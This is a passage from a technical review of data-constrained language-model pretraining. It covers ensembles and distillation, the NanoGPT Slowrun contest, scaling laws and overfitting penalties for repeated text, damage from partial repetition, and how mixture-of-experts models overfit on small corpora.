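The theory predicts that an ensemble benefits more when its members train separately than when they train together. If the benefit came only from having more parameters, this would make no difference. Allen-Zhu and Li found that ten networks trained jointly, as one big network, were barely better than a single network. In an early experiment with language models, Kim and colleagues found that training ten jointly improved the loss by only 0.02 nats. Presumably, once one member of a joint network has learned a feature, training no longer pushes the others to learn anything else.

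The explanation is still a conjecture for language models, because the study did not identify the features that different members had learned. The benefit of slightly overfitted members is consistent with their learning different views, but a simpler explanation fits equally well, in which each member memorises different accidental patterns in the data and averaging cancels them. This would also explain why joint training gains little, since jointly trained members no longer make independent errors.

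### Putting the ensemble back into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as a single model. Distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher), removes most of that computation. Kim and colleagues had the members of an ensemble generate billions of tokens of text without a prompt. They then trained a new 300-million-parameter model from scratch on a mixture of one part real text to nine parts generated text, with 16 passes over the real part.

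The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best 300-million-parameter model trained directly on the corpus and 3.32 for the ensemble of eight. The student therefore kept 0.21 of the ensemble's 0.25-nat improvement over the single model, or 83% when calculated from the unrounded losses. Its loss was also lower than 3.43, the estimated limit for directly trained models of any size.

A single teacher was enough for much of this improvement. A 300-million-parameter model with a loss of 3.71 generated text for a new model of the same size, and the student reached 3.43. The student had to train on real text too in order to improve on its teacher. In a comparison at equal training length, a student trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07, while one trained on equal parts real and generated text reached 3.44. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory treats such a student as an implicit ensemble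 of two, because it combines what the teacher learned with what its own random initialization leads it to learn.

A model with 300 million parameters reached a validation loss of 3.36 using only the original corpus and text generated by models trained on it. Lack of capacity therefore cannot explain why direct training stopped at 3.57. The failure is not one of optimisation in the usual sense either, since more passes over the corpus lower the training loss but eventually raise the validation loss. As with the counting language, the solution with the lowest training loss is not the one that predicts best. The generated text seems to provide some regularisation, because the best weight decay for the students was back at 0.1.

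### Measured losses and estimated limits

Kim and colleagues convert each loss into a data saving. They trained models with the standard recipe, which uses weight decay of 0.1, on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the results. The saving is the number of tokens at which this curve reaches that loss, divided by 200 million. A 5.17-fold saving means the standard recipe would need about 1.03 billion tokens to reach the same loss.

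| Method, on 200 million tokens | Validation loss | Data saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best size | 3.75 | 1 | Measured |
| One 300-million model, tuned weight decay | 3.57 | | Measured |
| One 1.4-billion model, tuned weight decay | about 3.47 (from the formula) | 2.09 | Trained model |
| One infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29 | Extrapolated |
| Eight 300-million models | 3.32 | | Measured |
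| One 300-million student of those eight | 3.36 | | Measured |
| Unlimited 300-million models | 3.27 | | Extrapolated |
| Five 1.4-billion models | | 3.75 | Trained models |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 | Extrapolated |

The largest saving measured with trained models is 3.75-fold. The 5.17-fold figure is extrapolated from other extrapolations, a procedure that the paper's stability checks did not cover. The researchers advise treating the limits as rough estimates. They also predict that the savings would persist on larger corpora, because the curves for all three recipes have similar shapes, but each curve is based on only four corpus sizes.

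The improvement also appeared on three multiple-choice tests of science and physical common sense, which the researchers did not look at until they had chosen their methods. The five 1.4-billion-parameter models averaged 64.4% on these tests, compared with 55.3% for the best model with ordinary weight decay. Guessing would score about 33%.

### A contest on 100 million tokens

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest on the same problem. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest validation loss wins. Three tracks limit training to 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. The fourth allows nearly unlimited computing, with a practical ceiling of 64 processors for a week.

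The starting entry followed Kim and colleagues. Q Labs likewise found that a 1.4-billion model beat a 2.7-billion one without enough regularisation, and that heavy weight decay reversed the order. Their first record used the larger model with a weight decay of 1.6 and some dropout. These are some of the later records on the unlimited track:

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
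| 26 February | One 2.7-billion model | 3.402 |
| 27 February | Eight such models, averaged | 3.264 |
| 5 March | Better architecture, then 1.5 times as much training per model | 3.166 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one's predictions | 3.126 |
| 19 March | Larger models, more repeated use of the middle layers | 3.045 |
| 23 April | More models and several smaller changes | 3.001 |

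Ensembles account for only part of the improvement. On the one-hour track, changes to one model's architecture and training lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 by late April, about half the distance to 3.001.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.987, the lowest Q Labs had reported by June 2026. The method builds an ensemble from a few training runs by saving many copies of the model during each run. Every two epochs, the learning rate falls to a low value, the program saves a copy, and the learning rate jumps up again, which pushes the model towards a different solution. After a warm-up, each new copy trains partly on the real next tokens and partly on the previous copy's predicted probabilities. The program then finds the best weight for each copy in the ensemble, using about 132,000 tokens set aside for that purpose.

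With 256 epochs in total, this reached a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight separate models trained for 32 epochs each. Without learning from the previous copy, it reached 3.028. The record of 2.987 took five runs, 480 saved copies and 960 epochs. When the program had to choose eight copies, six of its choices were not among the eight with the lowest individual losses, which again suggests that a good ensemble member makes different mistakes from the others.

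Ensembles help only when there is computing to spare, because a model early in its training gains more from another epoch than from being combined with other models. With four epochs of training in total, one model trained for all four had a loss of 3.365, while an ensemble of four models trained for one epoch each had a loss of 3.687.

### How much is a tenfold saving?

In March 2026, Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold reduction in data. Mandal and colleagues put their record at 12.9-fold by the same measure.

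These figures are not comparable with the 5.17-fold saving, because they are measured against a much weaker baseline. Q Labs compares losses with those of nanochat, a public project for training small models, which has a loss of 4.73 on 100 million tokens and 3.37 on 400 million. By that comparison, the contest's first entry, with a loss of 3.402, was already a saving of about 3.9-fold. Kim and colleagues used a standard recipe that had already tuned the number of passes over the corpus, so their savings exclude the gain from that tuning.

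The scale is also sensitive to small differences in loss. Nanochat's loss falls by only 0.08 nats between 1 billion and 1.4 billion tokens, so an error of 0.01 in an entry's loss changes its saving by about 0.5.

Tuning to the validation set could cause such an error. Every entry is scored on the same 10 million tokens, and each record is the best of many attempts, some of which will do well on those tokens by luck. Mandal and colleagues set aside separate text for weighting the copies, but they also tried nine strengths and seven temperatures for the learning between copies, and chose the size of the final ensemble by its validation loss. Most of their results come from single runs.

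The danger is probably small for the overall improvement. If the loss on individual tokens varies by about 3 nats, the average over 10 million tokens has a standard error of roughly 0.001, or somewhat more because neighbouring tokens are related. Chance variation of that size could change which of two results ranks first at 3.003 and 3.001, but it could not produce a fall from 3.402. On three multiple-choice tests, the record ensemble averaged 66.0% and the eight separate models averaged 64.4%. This difference is in the right direction but not much larger than the uncertainty in the scores. A single test on fresh held-out text would show how much of the last few hundredths of improvement in loss is real.

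## Hundreds of training runs on repeated text

Kim and colleagues compared model sizes mainly on one corpus of 200 million tokens. Other groups have trained hundreds of models on corpora of many sizes and fitted a single formula, called a scaling law, to the results. A scaling law for repeated text predicts the loss from the size of the model, the number of unique tokens and the number of epochs, so it implies when larger models overfit more. The published laws differ on this, and some cannot describe overfitting at all. The experiments behind the laws also held different things constant.

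### The law for fresh text

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss of a language model falls along a smooth curve as the model or its training set grows. The Chinchilla study of 2022 refined their curves into the formula that most later work builds on:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, none of them repeated. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of text.

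In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted this formula to 60 single-epoch runs on web text and got E = 1.84, A = 217, α = 0.30, B = 4,964 and β = 0.43. For a model with 100 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, the three terms are 1.84, 0.86 and 1.89, which add up to a loss of 4.59 nats. A model ten times larger would reduce the middle term to 0.43, and ten times more text would reduce the last term to 0.71.

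Because the terms for model size and amount of text are separate, a larger model lowers the predicted loss by the same amount however little text there is. That may be reasonable for a single epoch, but it means the formula cannot predict overfitting.

### The value of a repeated token

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for up to 1,500 epochs. In one set of runs, they kept the amount of compute fixed and replaced fresh tokens with repeated ones. Up to four epochs, the loss was almost the same as with fresh text. Returns then diminished rapidly, and by about 40 epochs further repetition no longer helped.

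To describe this, they replaced D in the Chinchilla law with a smaller number, the effective data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra epochs after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeated tokens lose their value. Lovelace and colleagues fitted this formula to their own runs and got R* = 7.75. With that value, four epochs on 100 million tokens (400 million tokens in total) are worth 349 million fresh tokens. Sixteen epochs (1.6 billion in total) are worth 763 million, and no number of epochs is worth more than 875 million. Muennighoff and colleagues discounted surplus parameters in the same way.

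Training for four epochs on the same text lowers the loss nearly as much as training on an equal amount of fresh text. But the owner of a small corpus doesn't have that fresh text, and the finding does not make four the best number of epochs. With 100 million unique tokens, the best model for a single epoch had about 7 million parameters and a loss of 8.10. The lowest loss in all the runs was 3.72, and it took roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs.

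The formula also cannot predict a rise in loss, because it assumes that more epochs can only increase effective data. Muennighoff and colleagues saw loss rise in their own runs when they used too many epochs or parameters, but they left this out of the formula because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found that too many parameters could raise the loss even with early stopping. Such rises are common without regularisation. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) used no weight decay or dropout, and about a quarter of their repeated runs ended with a higher loss than one epoch on the same text.

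### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues added a term that lets the loss rise. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. The runs with repetition covered 25 to 500 million parameters and 2 to 16 epochs. For each of these runs, they calculated the loss that the Chinchilla law would predict if every repeated token were fresh, and subtracted it from the measured loss. The difference grew with the number of extra epochs and with the size of the model, and it shrank with more unique tokens. Their simplest formula for it has one new constant, P:

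L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The third term counts a repeated token as a full token, and the fourth term penalizes the overfitting that the repetition causes. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, P was 0.023.

Suppose the corpus has 100 million unique tokens and training makes four passes, so R is 3. For a model with 100 million parameters, N/U is 1 and the penalty is 3P, or 0.07 nats. For a model with 1 billion parameters, N/U is 10 and the penalty is 30P, or 0.69 nats. The larger model's size lowers its loss by only 0.43 nats, so its predicted loss is 4.01, compared with 3.82 for the smaller one. On 400 million fresh tokens, the predicted losses would have been 3.32 for the larger model and 3.75 for the smaller one.

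The formula also gives the best number of epochs, which is the point where one more pass adds as much penalty as it removes from the third term:

best epochs = (βB × U^(1−β) / (P × N))^(1/(1+β))

This comes to 12 epochs for the 100-million-parameter model and 2.4 for the 1-billion-parameter model, so a model ten times larger should make about a fifth as many passes over the same corpus. If the corpus is ten times larger, the same model can make 2.5 times as many passes. If both grow tenfold, the best number of passes only halves.

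The penalty actually grows faster than this simple form suggests. In the best-fitting version, it is proportional to

R^1.68 × (N/U^0.64)^1.35

Doubling the number of extra epochs then roughly triples the penalty, and making the model ten times larger multiplies it by 22. In the example, the penalty becomes 0.02 nats for the smaller model and 0.38 for the larger one, small enough that the larger model has a slightly lower predicted loss, 3.70 against 3.76. The prediction for 1 billion parameters is an extrapolation in either case, since no run with repetition used a model that large.

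The effective-data formula explained 58% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs. Adding the new penalty term raised this to 95% with the one-constant version and 99% with the full version. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a law linking model size to data size fits repeated runs much better than one that treats them separately.

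The value of P varies between experiments, however. It changed by only 5% when Lovelace and colleagues switched to a more heavily filtered web corpus. But when they fitted the formula to the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published, P was 0.0029, an eighth of their own value. At that value, the penalty for the billion-parameter model would be 0.09 nats, and the larger model would easily outperform the smaller one. The two groups used different architectures, tokenizers and training code, and nobody has determined which difference matters.

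### Testing the recommended configurations

A formula with more constants will usually fit better, so Lovelace and colleagues also tested their law by using it to choose training settings. For a fixed number of unique tokens and a fixed amount of computing, they worked out which combination of model size and epochs each law predicted to be best, then trained a model with that combination. The amount of computing is the number of arithmetic operations, about six per parameter per training token.

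| Unique tokens | Operations | Chinchilla law | Effective data and parameters | Overfitting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280M parameters, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390M, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

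The last figure in each cell is the validation perplexity. The penalty law led to the lowest perplexity every time, with a larger model and fewer epochs than the other laws. Two rows also include the same model trained for different numbers of epochs. On 500 million tokens, the model with 700 million parameters had a perplexity of 18.48 after 5 epochs but 20.44 after 10, so doubling the compute made the model worse.

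The differences in perplexity are unlikely to be due to chance. Two of the 700-million-parameter runs were later repeated in another experiment, and their perplexities changed by only 0.01 and 0.04. Results on 19 language tasks are less reliable. In the middle row, the penalty law's model had an average loss of 1.30 bits per byte, against 1.35 and 1.36 for the others, but the rerun of the same configuration scored 1.36.

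These recommendations contradict Muennighoff and colleagues, who suggested increasing epochs slightly faster than parameters as compute grows. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the constants in the Chinchilla law. Muennighoff and colleagues used constants from the original Chinchilla runs, which explained only 71% of the variation among their own single-epoch runs, whereas constants fitted to their own runs explained 99%. With the corrected constants, the discount for surplus parameters almost disappeared, and even the effective-data formula favoured larger models and fewer epochs.

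### How weight decay changes the penalty

Kim and colleagues had found that the best weight decay for large models on a small corpus was up to 32 times the usual value. The penalty law suggests why. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments with stronger weight decay and fitted the constants again each time:

| Weight decay | Penalty constant P | Loss floor E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
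| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty by about 70%. In the example with four passes over 100 million tokens, the simple form's penalty for the billion-parameter model falls from 0.69 to 0.21 nats. Strong weight decay also raised the loss floor, and with a single epoch it did worse at every compute budget. The best setting therefore depends on how heavily training repeats the text. With 100 million unique tokens, a weight decay of 1.0 becomes the best of the four settings at about 10¹⁸ operations. With 400 million, that point comes at more than ten times as much compute.

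The tests support this. On 250 million unique tokens with 10¹⁹ operations, the best predicted configuration for ordinary weight decay was a 3-billion-parameter model trained for 2 epochs. Its perplexity was 23.13, slightly worse than that of the 700-million-parameter model trained with half the computing. With a weight decay of 1.0, a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 6 epochs reached 20.34.

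*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that smaller batches can also lower the validation loss when training repeats the data, even with weight decay and the learning rate tuned for each batch size. Lovelace and colleagues held both the batch size and the learning rate fixed, so their penalties are for a training recipe not tuned for repetition.

### A law that never turns upward

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, took the opposite approach. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters for up to 64 epochs, and chose the learning rate and weight decay by validation loss. Their law keeps the effective-data formula, so the loss levels off with more epochs and never rises. The difference from Muennighoff and colleagues is that R*, the most that repetition can add as a multiple of the corpus, varies from case to case:

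R* = K × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

The two laws conflict less than they seem to, because tuned weight decay removes much of the overfitting that the penalty is meant to describe. A law that levels off describes well-regularised training fairly well, but it fits training with default settings poorly. Lovelace and colleagues found that the plain effective-data formula explained 58% of the variation among repeated runs with a weight decay of 0.1, but 95% with a weight decay of 1.0.

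Their advice on epochs differs more. Qin and colleagues conclude that four epochs are right only for models of about 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, and that the number should fall as either the model or the amount of text per parameter grows. This conclusion extrapolates to models five times larger than any they trained. Lovelace and colleagues also advise fewer epochs for larger models, but in their law a larger corpus allows more epochs.

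The formula for R* shows where the disagreement lies. Multiplying it out gives U^−0.42 × N^0.01, so model size almost cancels out. For a fixed corpus, the law therefore predicts practically the same benefit from repetition for large and small models. Larger models seem to gain less only because they have a larger corpus at the same number of tokens per parameter. The exponents are uncertain (the first could lie between −0.71 and −0.15), so the cancellation may be partly luck.

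Qin and colleagues also found that training on repeated text required much stronger weight decay, "especially for small models". Their 30-million-parameter model needed 1.6, the highest value they tried, when trained for many passes over the data. Kim and colleagues had instead found that their largest model needed more weight decay (3.2) than their smallest (0.8).

The studies' designs may explain this. Kim and colleagues gave every model the same corpus. Qin and colleagues kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed, so their 370-million-parameter model had about twelve times as much text and twelve times as many training steps per epoch as their 30-million-parameter one. Weight decay acts at every step, so a model that trains for fewer steps before a passage repeats needs stronger weight decay to forget the same amount. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

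Another model can also extend a corpus by paraphrasing it. Qin and colleagues found that at 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrases helped more than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters, and less than repetition for models above about 190 million. The paraphrasing model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on far more text, so some of the benefit probably came from outside the corpus.

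### The same corpus or the same tokens per parameter

Chai and Xiong tested how much the answer depends on what an experiment holds constant. When they trained eight models on the same 1 billion tokens, the larger ones reached their lowest loss much sooner:

| Parameters | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|
| 127 million (smallest that overfitted) | 15.3 |
| Three sizes in between | 7.9, 5.8 and 4.1 |
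| 2 billion | 3.6 |

The three smallest models, with up to 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs. Chai and Xiong then gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, so that the corpus grew with the model. For models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4. On code, it fell from 3.1 to 2.5.

In another experiment, every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter in total, and half of those tokens came from a subset that the model saw eight times. On web text, this repetition raised the smallest model's loss by 0.032 bits per byte compared with fresh text, and the largest model's by 0.022. The increase was slightly smaller for larger models.

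The number of extra epochs times N/U accounts for the direction of all three results. Lovelace and colleagues use the same quantity in their simple penalty, and Chai and Xiong found that the harm from repetition was nearly proportional to it. It grows with the model if the corpus is fixed, but hardly changes if the corpus grows in proportion to the model. So larger models overfit more on the same small corpus because they have less text per parameter.

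Chai and Xiong also dispute Qin and colleagues' finding that repetition is worth less when there is more text per parameter. They measured the value of repeated tokens by finding how many fresh tokens would give the same model the same loss. A second epoch was worth nearly as much as fresh text in every case. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, but only after about ten epochs with 300. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to Qin and colleagues' use of a fitted curve instead of measured losses. Where the curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the loss causes a large error in the number of equivalent tokens. When Chai and Xiong calculated the values from a fitted curve, the trend disappeared.

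*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) supports them with a mathematical analysis of a simpler model and language-model runs in which larger corpora could be repeated for more epochs. Overall, the evidence is against Qin and colleagues on this point. But Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, and tuned weight decay probably helps most on small corpora, which could weaken or even reverse the trend.

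### Stopping at the best point

A small corpus doesn't necessarily call for a small model, even if larger models overfit sooner. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* reports that larger models reached a lower best loss when training mixed scarce text with plentiful text. After a fixed number of epochs, a large model may be well past its best point while a small one is still improving, but the large model can still reach a lower loss if each stops at its own best point.

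The full penalty formula shows how far this goes when there is no other text to mix in. These are its predictions for 100 million unique tokens and a weight decay of 0.1:

| Parameters | Loss after 4 epochs | Loss after 8 epochs | Best number of epochs | Loss at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.76 | 3.55 | 12 | 3.51 |
| 250 million | 3.60 | 3.52 | 7 | 3.51 |
| 500 million | 3.57 | 3.77 | 5 | 3.56 |
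| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 3.70 | 4.62 | 3 | 3.65 |

After four epochs the 500-million-parameter model is best, but after eight it is the worst of the three sizes tested. Choosing the best number of epochs for each size removes most of that gap, but the larger models still aren't better. Kim and colleagues' largest model likewise did worse than a smaller one until they strengthened weight decay. Early stopping alone is therefore not always enough to make a larger model worthwhile. According to the formula, a weight decay of 1.0 lowers the billion-parameter model's best loss from 3.65 to 3.50.

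One way to stop early is to keep the best checkpoint from a long run. The other is to start again with a shorter run whose learning rate falls to its final value by the chosen epoch. The shorter run usually gives a better model, since much of the improvement comes as the learning rate falls. Chai and Xiong warn that comparing checkpoints from the middle of a run can rank configurations in the wrong order.

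Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, avoided this problem by training a separate model to completion for each number of repetitions. Scarce text from a pool of 100 million tokens made up 80% of the training tokens, and general web text made up the rest. On a corpus of mathematics, a 520-million-parameter model had a loss 0.52 nats lower with 8 passes over the pool than with 16, even though the 8-pass run was half as long. The difference was 0.51 nats in a second experiment with six new seeds, and the loss was lower with 8 passes in all twelve pairs of runs.

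The number that suits a small model can work very badly for a large one. Using the best number for an 80-million-parameter model at 520 million parameters would have raised the loss by 0.85 nats on medical text and 2.49 nats on court opinions. Wang and Kanamori suggest using small models to choose three candidates and trying all three at full size. Among the seven numbers they originally tested, the three candidates included the best one for each corpus at both 200 million and 520 million parameters.

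### Mixing scarce text with plentiful text

The amount of other text in the mixture matters as much as the size of the model. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* mixed scarce text, such as German, mathematics or scientific papers, with ordinary web text that never repeated. If 50 million German tokens supply 5% of a run of 16 billion tokens, the model sees each of them 16 times. On a corpus of German alone, that would be 16 epochs, far more than four. In the mixture, the best number of repetitions for the scarce text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20.

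The likely reason is that the fresh text acts as a regulariser. Between repetitions of a German passage, the model trains on a lot of other text, which keeps changing its parameters and reinforces only what is useful beyond that passage. The best number of repetitions was still lower for a larger model. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German in the training data was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million.

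The paper's law discounts repeated German tokens as Muennighoff and colleagues do, but counts every web token in full. It also multiplies the data term by a power of N, so that a shortage of text hurts a larger model more. The law explained 95% of the variation on German when predicting longer runs of a model size it had been fitted to, and 65% for a larger model it had not been fitted to. In the median case, choosing the mixture by this law wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture, against 88% for a law that treated repeated tokens as fresh.

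Relaxing a quality filter is another way to reduce repetition. The top 1% of one web corpus, by an automatic quality score, held only 26 million tokens. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 for models that drew on this slice and 2.33 for models that drew on the top 10%. The top 10% was more useful, despite its somewhat lower quality, because it contained more text.

### Repeating a tenth of the training text

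Repeating only a small part of the training text can also do damage. Danny Hernandez and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) by repeating a small subset many times within a larger training set. When the repeated subset supplied 90% of the training tokens and the model saw it between 100 and 10,000 times, the loss on new text fell, rose and fell again during training, a form of double descent. The loss peaked as the model began to memorise the subset. In one series with 122 repetitions, models with up to 100 million parameters followed the usual scaling curve, but larger ones performed worse than the curve predicted.

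Hernandez and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, so the small ones had far more text per parameter. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) set the length of training in proportion to model size, for models with 34 to 344 million parameters. 90% of the training text was fresh, and the other 10% came from a pool of documents that the model saw repeatedly. The total amount of repeated text was fixed, so a pool a tenth as large appeared ten times as often.

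The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repetitions. For the 34-million-parameter model, the worst case was about 1,400 repetitions of a pool of 50,000 tokens. For the 344-million-parameter model, it was about 155 repetitions of 4.5 million tokens. Over the whole range, the worst number of repetitions was roughly inversely proportional to model size. If the trend continued, the worst number for a model with 6 billion parameters would be about ten. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because at about 60 billion parameters the worst number would fall to one, which means no repetition.

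In the worst cases the loss was only 1.0 to 4.2% higher than with fresh text. Chudnovsky and colleagues also expressed the damage as wasted computing. At 344 million parameters, the worst run was only as good as a model trained on fresh text with 67% of the computing, so a tenth of the text wasted a third of the computing. The waste was 19% at 34 million parameters. A small rise in loss means a large waste because loss falls slowly as computing increases. On their fitted curve, removing a third of the computing raises the loss by only about 0.08 nats. The curve has three constants and was fitted to six runs, so the 33% is less certain than the existence of the peak.

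Limited storage capacity is unlikely to have caused the damage. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the larger model could store about 1.2 billion bits, while the pool of 4.5 million tokens contains perhaps 20 million. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a much simpler setting, a linear regression in which the learner cannot see some of the variables that determine the answer. These hidden variables act as noise, which averages out over many different examples. Copies of one example all carry the same noise, so it looks like a pattern. A few copies have little influence, and a very small pool does limited harm because the learner can fit it without changing much else. The harm peaks between these extremes, where the pool is repeated often enough to influence the learner and is large enough to distort predictions for new examples.

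The order of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same 1 billion tokens for the same number of epochs, but in some runs they repeated each portion of the corpus several times in a row before moving on. This raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte, which is more than 1 nat per token. It also nearly closed the gap between the loss on new text and the loss on training text. A small gap usually suggests that a model has not overfitted, but here the model had probably forgotten the earlier portions by the end, so it predicted old and new text almost equally badly.

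## Models with extra stored parameters

The scaling laws for repeated text link overfitting to N/U, the number of parameters per unique token. They come from models that use every parameter for every token. Many newer models store far more parameters than they use for any one token, so it is unclear whether N should count all the stored parameters or only those used for each token.

The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) combines a main network, which is a mixture of experts with 552 billion parameters, with lookup tables that are indexed by short runs of tokens and hold another 196 billion. It uses only 8 billion parameters for each token it reads in a prompt and 16 billion for each token it writes. Both designs overfit badly on small corpora, but this model is in little danger of overfitting because it was trained on 45 trillion tokens, about 60 per stored parameter.

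### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of an ordinary transformer contains an attention mechanism and a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router reads h, the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, and gives every expert a score. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

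y = Σ gᵢ(h) × Eᵢ(h)

Here Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(h) is the weight the router gives it.

A typical small mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network in each layer with 64 experts, each a quarter as wide, and runs four of them for each token. It therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as the ordinary, or dense, transformer. It has about 244 million parameters in total, and each token uses about 82 million of them, called the active parameters.

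When there is plenty of fresh text to train on, the extra parameters improve predictions with almost no extra computation. They seem to help most with storing information. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) found that adding experts kept improving memorisation, while performance on reasoning tasks levelled off.

### Dense models and mixtures on repeated text

In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared dense models with mixtures that had the same number of active parameters, at about 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion. The largest mixture had 8.5 billion parameters in total. Every model trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter, counting repeats, so more repetition meant a smaller corpus. The smallest models, for example, made either one pass over 1.6 billion tokens or 32 passes over 50 million.

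Dense models' validation loss rose only slightly with up to about 8 passes, but the models deteriorated sharply beyond 64. Mixtures had already deteriorated noticeably at 4 passes. Their loss was still lower than that of the dense models up to 16 passes, but higher at 32. The table gives averages over five seeds for the smallest model size, with validation loss also averaged over 11 collections of text.

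| Model with 80 million active parameters | Passes | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 4.57 | 4.81 |
| Mixture of 64 experts | 1 | 4.26 | 4.46 |
| Dense | 32 | 4.27 | 5.48 |
| Mixture of 64 experts | 32 | 3.17 | 6.32 |

The mixture went from leading the dense model by 0.35 nats to trailing it by 0.84. Variation between seeds cannot explain a reversal of that size, since the standard deviations were 0.05 or less. The mixture also fitted its training text far better than the dense model did, so this is overfitting and not an optimisation failure. The pattern was nearly the same for web text, code, academic papers and Wikipedia.

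The losses are high for models of this size, though. The formula that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to fresh web text gives about 3.3 nats for a dense model with 82 million parameters and 1.6 billion tokens. The learning rate may be part of the reason, because its warmup took 2,000 steps, at least half of each of these short runs. Better tuning might shift the thresholds of 4, 8 and 32 passes. It probably wouldn't remove the difference between the designs, which also appeared in the largest models, whose runs were more than ten times as long.

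### Which parameters count

Jha and colleagues raised the total number of parameters in two ways while keeping the active number fixed. They added experts of the same size, and they made 64 experts larger while running fewer of them per token. Both changes made the models more sensitive to repetition. The dense model with 194 million parameters responded to repetition much like the mixture-of-experts models with 80 million active parameters. Its response fell between those of the mixtures with 158 million and 244 million total parameters.

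Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, had reached a similar conclusion with T5, a model that learns to fill in gaps in text. A mixture-of-experts model with 701 million parameters overfitted almost exactly as a dense model with 784 million did, although it used 39% of the computing. When they halved the parameters by using each layer twice, with about the same amount of computing, repeating the training data did less harm.

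In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, performance depended on how many parameters a model used for each token as well as on its total. An autoregressive mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active for each token, made 96 passes over a billion tokens. It did worse than a dense model with 1 billion parameters, as expected, but also worse than a dense model with 8 billion, which uses all of its parameters for each token.

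The role of N/U is also less clear here than in the scaling laws. Jha and colleagues repeated the comparison with four times as much training, so at any given number of passes the corpus was four times as large. The damage was almost unchanged, though it should have been much smaller if it depended only on the number of passes and N/U. The models also had four times as many steps in which to memorise, which may have cancelled the benefit of the extra text.

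Another kind of sparsity seems to have the opposite effect. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse training kept repeated text useful for longer, and that with a fixed corpus, loss was lowest at about 50% sparsity. Its sparse models apparently had weights removed from a dense network, so they stored fewer parameters instead of more. This result is consistent with the view that stored parameters drive the overfitting.

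### When the corpus becomes tiny

As Jha and colleagues increased the number of passes, validation loss rose to a peak and then fell. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated only a tenth of the training text. By 512 passes over about 3 million tokens, the training loss of Jha and colleagues' smallest dense model was below 0.01 nats. At their most extreme setting, roughly a million passes over 1,500 tokens, validation loss may have risen again.

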